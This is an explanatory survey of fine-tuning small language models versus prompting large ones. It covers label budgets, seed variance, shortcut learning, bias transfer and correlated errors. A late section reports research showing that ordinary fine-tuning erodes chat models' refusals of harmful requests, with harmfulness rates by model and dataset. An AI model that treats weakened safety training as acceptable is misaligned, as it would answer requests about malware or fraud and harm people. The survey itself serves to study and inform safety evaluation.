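Few developers have 170,000 labelled examples. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how many a fine-tuned model needs to overtake Jev, a paid service released in September 2026. Jev is a typed decision model, which takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. It needs no labels for the task, so it competes with fine-tuned classifiers. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early research on such models, traces the idea partly to GPT-3, which popularised scoring possible answers by their probability.

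Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a 2021 encoder related to BERT, on training sets of increasing size. They also trained QLoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. The two columns on the right give the range within which each model clearly overtook Jev:

| Task | Categories | Jev, macro F1 | DeBERTa with all labels | Labels DeBERTa needed | Labels QLoRA needed |
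|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 75.2 | 87.0 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question type (TREC-6) | 6 | 92.2 | 97.1 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to an assistant (HWU64) | 64 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 150 | 97.8 | 98.0 | Not reached | 500–2,500 |

On CLINC150, DeBERTa had no clear lead even with all 14,939 examples, and QLoRA led by only 0.4 points with 2,500. With 100 labeled examples, a third of the categories had no training example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev.

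About a hundred labels were enough on hate speech because Jev did badly there. Jev and two similar models assigned 44–58% of their total probability to hate speech, which made up 31% of the examples. People disagree about where offensive language becomes hate speech, and a model can't infer from the category names alone where these annotators drew the line. People disagree much less about categories such as "book a flight", so labels help less with them.

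The figures somewhat understate the number of labels needed, because Iqbal and colleagues used additional labelled data to choose between versions of each model. The task was also easier than the category counts suggest, because the models chose among at most 22 options, which always included the right answer. Jev is not a general chat model, so the thresholds could be different for a well-prompted one. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared decision models, trained classifiers and generative models, and also found that their ranking depended on whether labels for the task were available.

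Without labelled examples, large models have a clear advantage over ordinary encoders. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without task training, the best prompted model had 12 billion weights and an average F1 of 0.67, while base encoders and the smallest language models scored roughly 0.3. But Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a model specialised for judging how well a document matches a query, scored highest, about 5 points above the best prompted model. The prompted models were small by current standards, so their scores understate what prompting can achieve.

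### Retrieval and the new encoders

In retrieval, the advantage of encoders lies more in saving computation than in accuracy. A fine-tuned encoder can turn each document into a vector once, in advance. When a query arrives, the system computes one more vector and looks for the nearest ones. A prompted model would have to process every document again for every query, which is impractical for a collection of a million. Developers therefore often use an encoder to find a few relevant passages and a large model to write an answer from them, so the growth of chatbots has increased the use of encoders.

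Warner and colleagues designed ModernBERT with such uses in mind. They noted that over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face were encoders for retrieval, many of them still built on the original BERT. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as BERT. In every third layer, each token can attend to the whole text, and in the other layers only to a window of 128 tokens around it. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head computes about 67 million scores with ordinary attention and about 1 million with the window.

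ModernBERT also avoids padding, the blank tokens that BERT adds to make all the texts in a batch equally long. On one GPU, ModernBERT-Base processed about 147,000 tokens per second on short texts of mixed length, compared with about 90,000 for BERT-Base. When every text had exactly 512 tokens, BERT was faster, processing 180,000 tokens per second compared with ModernBERT's 148,000. ModernBERT-Base scored 41.6 on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests, and BERT-Base scored 38.9.

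Other groups have since extended ModernBERT's design, especially to languages other than English. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) introduces a Turkish encoder and calls ModernBERT the de facto basis for such adaptations. It also reports that mmBERT covers more than 1,800 languages. *moBERTo* (2026) adapted ModernBERT to Portuguese by training it on about 60 billion more tokens. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) presents Icelandic encoders with 12 million to 1 billion weights, and *NeoMME* (2026) lists several other successors. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a compact encoder for classification and retrieval, appeared in November.

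These releases show that researchers still think encoders are worth training. They are weaker evidence of demand from companies, since the people who build encoders have an interest in saying that production systems rely on them. There is less evidence on extraction, such as finding names in text, than on classification. Warner and colleagues say that encoders often match specialised large models at extraction, but their experiments compare encoders only with one another.

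### When each approach makes sense

Prompting is the better choice when developers have little labelled data or the task changes often, because they can add a category by editing the prompt instead of labelling new data and retraining. It is also the only practical choice for summaries, explanations and other open-ended output, which encoders like BERT can't write well. Another advantage is that prompting is easy to start using. Rafe and Das cite an analysis that found 2,170 public software projects calling Jev within weeks of its launch.

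Fine-tuning a small model makes more sense than prompting a large one for a task that stays the same and runs millions of times, or that needs an answer within a fraction of a second. It also lets the developer keep confidential text on the organisation's own machines and control when the model changes, whereas the provider of a paid service can update its model and alter the answers. Prompting a large open-weight model locally offers the same privacy and control, but it usually needs much more hardware.

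A fine-tuned classifier can also be better at selecting which cases to pass on to a person. Iqbal and colleagues set each system to accept about 80% of its answers on financial sentiment and leave the rest for checking. DeBERTa, trained on all the labels, got 7.9% of its accepted answers wrong, compared with 20.5% for Jev.

Many organisations can use both a fine-tuned model and a prompted large one. At Walmart, Mathur and colleagues combined RoBERTa with GPT-3.5 and got an F1 of 97.5%, slightly better than RoBERTa alone, at 4.4% of the cost of using only GPT-3.5. These models are old, but using a cheap classifier for most texts and an expensive model for the rest would still save money with newer ones. A developer can also start with prompting and fine-tune a small model later, once the categories have settled and enough checked answers have accumulated.

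### Open weights and the closed frontier

The strongest models of late 2026 are available only as paid services, so developers can't download and fine-tune them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far downloadable models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index that combines several benchmarks.

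On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

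Other estimates of how far open models lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, intentionally or not, so the longer estimate may be closer to the difference that users notice.

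Even a ten-month lag should matter little for sorting messages or finding names, where small fine-tuned models from 2018 are still competitive. It matters more for long, difficult tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, but that both can handle tasks under eight hours. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation.

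Some downloadable models are too large to fine-tune on one GPU. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, over 7,000 times as many as ModernBERT-Base. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 2.2 terabytes, and even LoRA would need all of them in memory during training. Developers with one GPU can use such a model only through someone else's servers, so they still mostly download and fine-tune small models.

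## Repeated runs and challenge tests of fine-tuned models

A developer who fine-tunes a small model usually judges it by one score from one training run, on held-out examples from the same collection as the training data. Some researchers have checked such scores by repeating the training with only the random seed changed. The seed determines random choices such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the new output layer. Others have written challenge tests, whose examples a model can't get right by relying on quirks of its training data.

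### Fine-tuning the same model hundreds of times

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured the instability that had led Devlin and colleagues to keep the best of several BERT-Large runs on small datasets. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times with identical settings. On three small datasets they combined 25 seeds for the output layer with 25 seeds for the data order, and on the larger SST-2 they combined 15 with 15:

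| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 625 | 625 | 625 | 225 |
| Standard deviation | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Best earlier result for BERT-Large | 90.7 | 70.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 |
| Best run | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |

Much of the spread in scores on the small datasets comes from failed runs, which scored about the same as always giving the more common answer. The two kinds of seed mattered about equally, although the output layer holds only 2,048 of the network's 340 million weights.

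On MRPC, the best run of plain BERT-Large beat RoBERTa's published score of 90.9. A researcher who tries many seeds for a new method and few for an old one could therefore report progress where there is none. The best-run scores are also too high, because the best run is chosen using the same examples that it is scored on. On RTE, which has only 277 validation examples, the best of 625 runs gained 6.9 points, or 19 more correct answers.

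*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs on MRPC for each of BERT-Base and BERT-Large. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. The paper estimates that these would fall to 0.21 and 2.08 with unlimited test examples. BERT-Large runs therefore really differ in quality, while most of the variation in BERT-Base comes from which particular test sentences a run happens to get right. There is little to gain from picking a seed for BERT-Base, since the 15% of runs that did best on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

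### Why some runs fail

Researchers had blamed the failures on small datasets and on catastrophic forgetting, which Howard and Ruder had tried to prevent in ULMFiT. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations on BERT-Large in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. The models from failed runs had become somewhat worse at predicting words, but they had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from guessing between two labels, so new learning can't have displaced the old knowledge.

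CoLA, MRPC and QNLI were each cut to 1,000 examples to test the effect of dataset size. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. When the models were trained for as many updates as on the full datasets, only one of 25 runs failed on CoLA, and none of the 25 failed on either MRPC or QNLI. Small datasets make runs fail mainly because three epochs give the network so few updates.

Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to the start of training, when the corrections that reach the lower layers can shrink almost to nothing. A detail of the original BERT procedure made this more likely. Its training algorithm, Adam, is a version of gradient descent that divides a running average of recent slopes by a running measure of their size. Both start at zero and are too small at first, the measure of size especially, and dividing by too small a number makes the early steps too large. Adam's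 designers had corrected for this by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

The factor is about 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Devlin and colleagues left it out, so their tenth step was more than six times as large as it should have been. Fine-tuning on RTE takes fewer than 500 updates, so the omission affects the whole run.

The remedy is to restore the correction and train for 20 epochs. Over 25 seeds, Mosbach and colleagues got these development scores:

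| | Usual procedure: mean | Standard deviation | Best | New procedure: mean | Standard deviation | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

On RTE, the usual procedure's average is below the 53% accuracy of always giving the more common answer. The new procedure raised average scores far more than best scores, as expected if it mainly prevents failures. Scores with Mixout, an earlier method meant to limit forgetting, still had a standard deviation of 20.9 on CoLA. The new procedure does not remove the variation among successful runs with the same training loss.

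### Varying the pre-training seed

The runs above all started from the same downloaded weights. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, instead pre-trained BERT-Base 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each model five times per task. On most tasks, Google's original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. But it scored higher than all of them on QQP and lower than all of them on SQuAD, perhaps partly because the training set-ups differed slightly.

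Models with similar scores often disagreed about individual examples. Two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights gave the same answer on 93.6% of MNLI examples, and two from different pre-training runs agreed on 90.1%. On RTE the figures were 74.3% and 73.0%, so classifiers fine-tuned from the same downloaded weights can disagree on roughly a quarter of examples.

Sellam and colleagues also proposed a way to tell real improvements from noise. Their program draws random samples, with repetition, from both the pre-training seeds and the test examples, and recalculates the difference between two methods for each one. If the difference often changes sign, it may well be due to chance. They used it to compare five models after one million and two million pre-training updates. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4% on MNLI and from 64.4% to 65.5% on RTE. The gain on MNLI was smaller but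 almost never changed sign, while the gain on RTE changed sign in 14% of the samples.

### A shortcut based on word overlap

Suppose an entailment model gets the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can reach the right answer, entailment, by working out who paid whom, or by a cruder rule of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The rule fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it works on most of a dataset without the model performing the intended task.

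McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that MNLI's training set favors this shortcut, with 2,158 pairs that fit it and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with another crude rule about the word "not".

They then built a challenge set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. BERT-Base, fine-tuned on MNLI, was almost always right on the first half but did much worse on the second than the 50% expected from guessing. In that second half, it scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs that differed only in having the subject and object swapped. People recruited online averaged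 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both halves. Three trained linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data, since BERT can distinguish subjects from objects in other tests. When they added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without them. But the model may have learned the templates more than the grammar. In one test, they left passive sentences that entail the hypothesis out of the training data but kept those that don't. BERT then got every withheld example wrong, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

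### Cue words in an argument test

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a shortcut that relies on single words. In their task, a model gets a claim and a reason and must choose which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

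On a task of choosing which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim, BERT-Large reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, close to the 80% average for untrained people. Its median was 71%, and five runs failed to train. But the correct assumption contained "not" more often than the wrong one. When only one of the two had the word, choosing that one gave the right answer 61% of the time. BERT still reached 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, even though there is no logical basis for choosing between them without the claim and the reason.

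Niven and Kao balanced the cues by adding a copy of each example with the claim negated, which made the other assumption correct. Every word then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT, still trained on the original examples, averaged 50% on the balanced test, and its best run scored 53%.

"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The balanced test supports this for a model trained on these 1,210 examples, though it can't show what BERT would learn from better ones. The paper's attribution of BERT's entire 77% accuracy to the summed gains from different cues is weaker, because it compares the best runs of several unstable models.

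### Testing one ability at a time

HANS and the argument test each look for particular shortcuts. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a general method called CheckList, based on the way programmers test software. The tester lists the abilities that a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- simple examples with known answers
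- changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in an airline review
- changes that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a complaint

Templates turn each idea into hundreds of examples. These are some of the failure rates, in percent, for BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base after fine-tuning on SST-2 for sentiment and on QQP for duplicate questions:

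| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Sentiment: "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Sentiment: replacing one place name with another | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Questions: before or after becoming an agent | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions: is an adviser or used to be one | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| Questions: "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | 65.8 | 98.6 |

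BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate on QQP, above the estimated human score. Their failure rates on the challenge tests don't show how often they would be wrong in practice, because the testers chose sentences to expose errors. On real SST-2 sentences that contain a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%.

CheckList also helped people who had not designed it find bugs. Eighteen practitioners spent two hours testing a BERT model. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, while those with the full set of tools found 6.2. A Microsoft team used CheckList for about five hours and found many previously unknown bugs in its commercial sentiment service, which it had already tested extensively.

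### One hundred models with nearly the same score

Most of these challenge results describe one fine-tuned copy of each model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-Base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the data order and the output layer's starting values. They then tested all 100 copies on HANS. The HANS rows cover pairs whose words overlap but whose correct answer is "not entailment":

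| Test | Lowest accuracy (%) | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, all such word-overlap pairs | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Extra phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the original HANS experiment was therefore at the bottom of a wide range, and a different seed could have led to a much milder conclusion about BERT. MNLI scores don't distinguish the copies that did well on HANS from those that did badly. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the two groups are in separate basins, regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. A run that starts towards one basin is unlikely to end up in the other.

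The pre-training seed also affects results. Among the 25 MultiBERTs, accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pre-training runs. Two models agreed on 88.3% of these pairs when they shared a pre-training run and on 81.9% when they did not, a larger gap than on MNLI.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. For example, suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the grammar supports entailment and x₂ is 1 if the words overlap. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training and test example, all weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 give the same score. One run may end with the weights (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). For a pair whose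 words overlap but whose grammar does not support entailment, the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the training data itself favours the wrong rule, so that every run has the same defect. The 100 BERTs seem to show both problems. Nearly all of them failed on passives, so trying more seeds would not help with those. Results on swapped subjects and objects depended on chance, and a better model could be found without losing MNLI accuracy.

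### Larger models, more data and newer evidence

Some of these failures become rarer with better models and training. In 2020, Lifu Tu and colleagues reported that larger models, more pre-training data and longer fine-tuning all improved accuracy on HANS. They traced the gains to the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. Pre-training helped little when such examples were scarce. This fits the improvement from adding HANS-style pairs to MNLI.

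The progress is uneven, however. RoBERTa was pre-trained on far more text than BERT and avoided several of BERT's CheckList failures, but it did worse on other tests. Since the comparison used only one copy of each model, some of the differences may be due to the seed. A larger network can also be harder to train. BERT-Large, for example, was much less stable than BERT-Base.

Seeds still affect the much larger models that developers now fine-tune, though usually less. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports three LoRA runs each for models with 8 and 14 billion weights. In one training condition, scores on tests of knowledge, school mathematics and programming had standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but nothing in these results resembles the failures of BERT-Large on CoLA.

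Even a small spread can exceed the improvements researchers report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes using one run of each, then repeated one recipe with different seeds. The variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions. Some differences the project had already reported were too small to mean anything.

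Safety scores can vary more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five models that differ only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase was much less consistent. Such comparisons are still rare for large models because repeated fine-tuning is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. Repeated pre-training costs even more. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises one such study of GPT-style models, in which most runs developed similarly but a few were outliers.

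These seed studies don't settle whether large fine-tuned models still rely on shortcuts like word overlap. A stable benchmark score is weak evidence of this either way, since the 100 BERTs scored very consistently on MNLI.

### One checkpoint and one run

For a developer who has downloaded one model and fine-tuned it once, a good held-out score is reasonable evidence that the model will do well on new texts of the same kind, especially if the training set is large. If the score is close to what the model would get by always giving the most common label, the run may simply have failed, so it is worth trying other seeds and longer training before concluding that the base model is the problem. With a few thousand examples, a difference of one or two points between two models trained once each is very weak evidence that one is better. Repeating each run five times takes little compute at that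 size and gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary.

The held-out score is much weaker evidence of how a model handles negation, unusual word order or anything else that is rare in the data. Published challenge results for the same base model are not enough either, because another fine-tuning run may behave differently. Developers should therefore test the exact weights they plan to use, with short examples of whatever matters for their task, and test again after every retraining, even on unchanged data. If several runs have about the same ordinary score, these tests can help developers choose between them, as long as they keep some examples back for a final check.

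## Experiments on what a fine-tuned model inherits from its base

Challenge tests examine one fine-tuned model at a time, but thousands of models may start from the same downloaded file, and a defect in that file could affect all of them. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so only experiments can show which defects remain afterward.

### The homogenisation argument

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model, such as BERT or GPT-3, that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The report described the history of AI as one of growing homogenisation, meaning that developers build more and more applications in the same way. Machine learning gave many applications the same learning algorithm, deep learning gave them the same network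 architecture, and foundation models gave them the same trained weights.

If most developers build on a few models, an improvement to one of those models can benefit many applications, and a flaw can harm them. The report's abstract states as fact that all adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model. Its later chapters qualify this claim. They call for research on how far shared training data causes uniform failures in adapted models, and add that "Homogenization is not inevitable." A companion article, Stanford CRFM's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), calls the consolidation a "double-edged sword".

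Repairing a base model does not fix the copies that people have already downloaded and fine-tuned, because each copy has its own weights. To benefit from the repair, someone has to fine-tune again from the new version. Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that developers who find a flaw in an adapted model have no automatic way to report it to the base model's maker, who might otherwise notice reports of the same flaw in many applications.

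### Social bias before and after fine-tuning

The bias transfer hypothesis is that stereotypes in a pre-trained model carry over into models fine-tuned from it. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) by changing the bias in RoBERTa-Base and measuring the effect after fine-tuning.

Steed and colleagues' first task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The data contained over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. Before fine-tuning, they compared the probabilities that RoBERTa gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". After fine-tuning, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified an occupation in biographies that had originally used "she" and those that had used "he". If it correctly identified 78% of the male surgeons and 60% of the female ones, for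 example, the men would be 1.3 times as likely to get the right label.

The second task was to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers looked at 50 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim". For each word, they measured how negative RoBERTa's completions were before fine-tuning and how often the fine-tuned classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that contained it.

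The most informative test compared the pre-trained model with a network that started from random weights, which can't have inherited anything. After training on the biographies, the network's biases across occupations closely matched those of the pre-trained model, with a correlation of 0.93. On toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64. Skipping pre-training modestly reduced the median bias on these comments, but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay". The toxic-comment result is weaker evidence because the network without pre-training was also much less accurate (67.4% against 94.3%).

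Steed and colleagues also tried a published method for removing bias from a model's vectors. It reduced the bias they measured in RoBERTa. But after fine-tuning, surgeons described as "he" were still 1.3 times as likely as those described as "she" to get the right label, no matter how strong the correction was.

A regression across all these versions suggested that the bias came mainly from the labelled data. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A change in RoBERTa's own bias as large as the one the correction had achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Bias before and after fine-tuning was correlated, but mainly because the pre-training text and the labelled data contain the same stereotypes.

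These results seriously challenge the simple claim that fine-tuned models inherit bias, but the base model did matter when Steed and colleagues changed the labelled data. Balancing the numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation had almost no effect. Deleting every comment that mentioned a given group also had almost no effect when the classifier started from RoBERTa. That classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, an association the researchers suspect it had picked up from insults on the web. The old pattern of bias disappeared only when they both deleted the comments and started from random weights, which left a correlation of 0.09.

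A reasonable reading is that the labelled examples mostly determine the model's bias on the subjects they cover, and that associations from pre-training remain on other subjects. This would explain why deleting sensitive words can be a poor remedy for a developer who starts from a downloaded model.

Some changes to the base model persist through later fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks with an extra objective that reduced bias. They then replaced the output layer, fine-tuned the model on another task without that objective, and reported less bias in the final model. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own findings, because the reduction in bias itself came from fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues' study covers one English model and two classification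 tasks. The labelled examples used to fine-tune a chatbot determine much less of its output than a classifier's do, so more of the base model's bias could remain.

### When several systems make the same mistakes

Even if every system built on a base model is fairly accurate, the systems may fail the same people. Suppose two employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 suitable applicants. The number whom both reject depends on how far the mistakes overlap:

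| Relation between the mistakes | Rejected by each | Rejected by both | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) | 1 |
| Partly shared | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) | 4 |
| Identical | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 10 |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. When the mistakes are independent, an applicant misjudged by one employer will usually be assessed fairly by the other, but with a shared mistake both employers misjudge the applicant.

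The last column is a measure that Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call outcome homogenisation. For k systems it is

H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₖ)

where Pᵢ is the failure rate of system i. A value above 1 means that the systems fail the same people more often than their separate error rates would lead one to expect.

The first experiments used credit records and US census data to test the effect of shared training data. Classifiers trained on the same people generally had a higher H than those trained on separate samples, although error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed close to 1, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss the effect.

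Sharing a pre-trained model gave mixed results. In one experiment on detecting earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, networks trained from scratch had a higher H than networks built on CLIP, a pre-trained image model. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

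For text, they adapted RoBERTa-Base to four classification tasks in three ways. Training only a new output layer gave the highest H. Full fine-tuning and a method that leaves 99.92% of the pre-trained weights unchanged both gave lower values, so the number of shared weights is evidently a poor guide to how similar the results will be. The experiment had no networks trained from scratch, so it can't show whether using RoBERTa made the outcomes more alike.

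The MultiBERTs provide part of that missing comparison. Their predictions on the misleading HANS pairs suggest that sharing a base model makes errors more alike, but that even separately pre-trained models make similar errors.

### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same on a much larger scale. They examined cases in which two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer:

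| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3 | 12.7 |
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0 | 33.3 |

When two closely related models both get a question wrong, they can give the same wrong answer nearly every time. Meta used its text models to build a 90-billion-parameter model that handles images. On HELM, this model and a related 70-billion-parameter text model gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that two models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed in 99.9% of such cases, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

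On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement between models, and sharing a developer with 6.6 points more. Both differences are fairly small compared with the gap of about 30 points between average agreement and the agreement expected from random choice. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Choosing a model from another company therefore gives less protection against shared errors than one might hope.

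Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two good models will also agree if the answer key is wrong. The figures show that models often choose the same answer, but they overstate how much of this agreement comes from shared data or components.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Every employer had the same vacancy and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked people independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all employers used the same model, 75% would get none, however many employers there were.

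Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case agreement among the models would be correct. Researchers disagree about how harmful such uniformity is. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argue that a single shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall, even if it is the most accurate one available and nothing unexpected happens. The philosophical paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out everywhere. Kim and colleagues mention the counterargument that applicants who do get offers have more of them to choose from. The objection to correlated errors is strongest when the decision is clearly wrong, as when every available filter deletes the same harmless comment.

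### Safety training and ordinary fine-tuning

After pre-training, developers usually train chat models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Someone who fine-tunes a chat model would like the new model to inherit those refusals.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, checked whether the refusals survive fine-tuning on harmless data. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Each model made one pass over the data. The researchers then gave it 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses with the worst rating:

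| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The models got worse in all five cases, although nobody was trying to weaken them. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than other kinds. Qi and colleagues suggest that catastrophic forgetting may have erased part of the safety training. Another possibility is that training on only helpful answers pushes a model towards answering everything.

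Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data only partly offset the rise in harmful responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 examples and to 22.1% with 1,000, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

These two models are old, and their successors may keep more of their safety training when fine-tuned. Later work, including the 2025 comparison of models that differed only in their seed, has found a change in the same direction. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model for schoolchildren, an example from Qi and colleagues, can't rely on the safety tests that the base model passed.

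### Emergent misalignment

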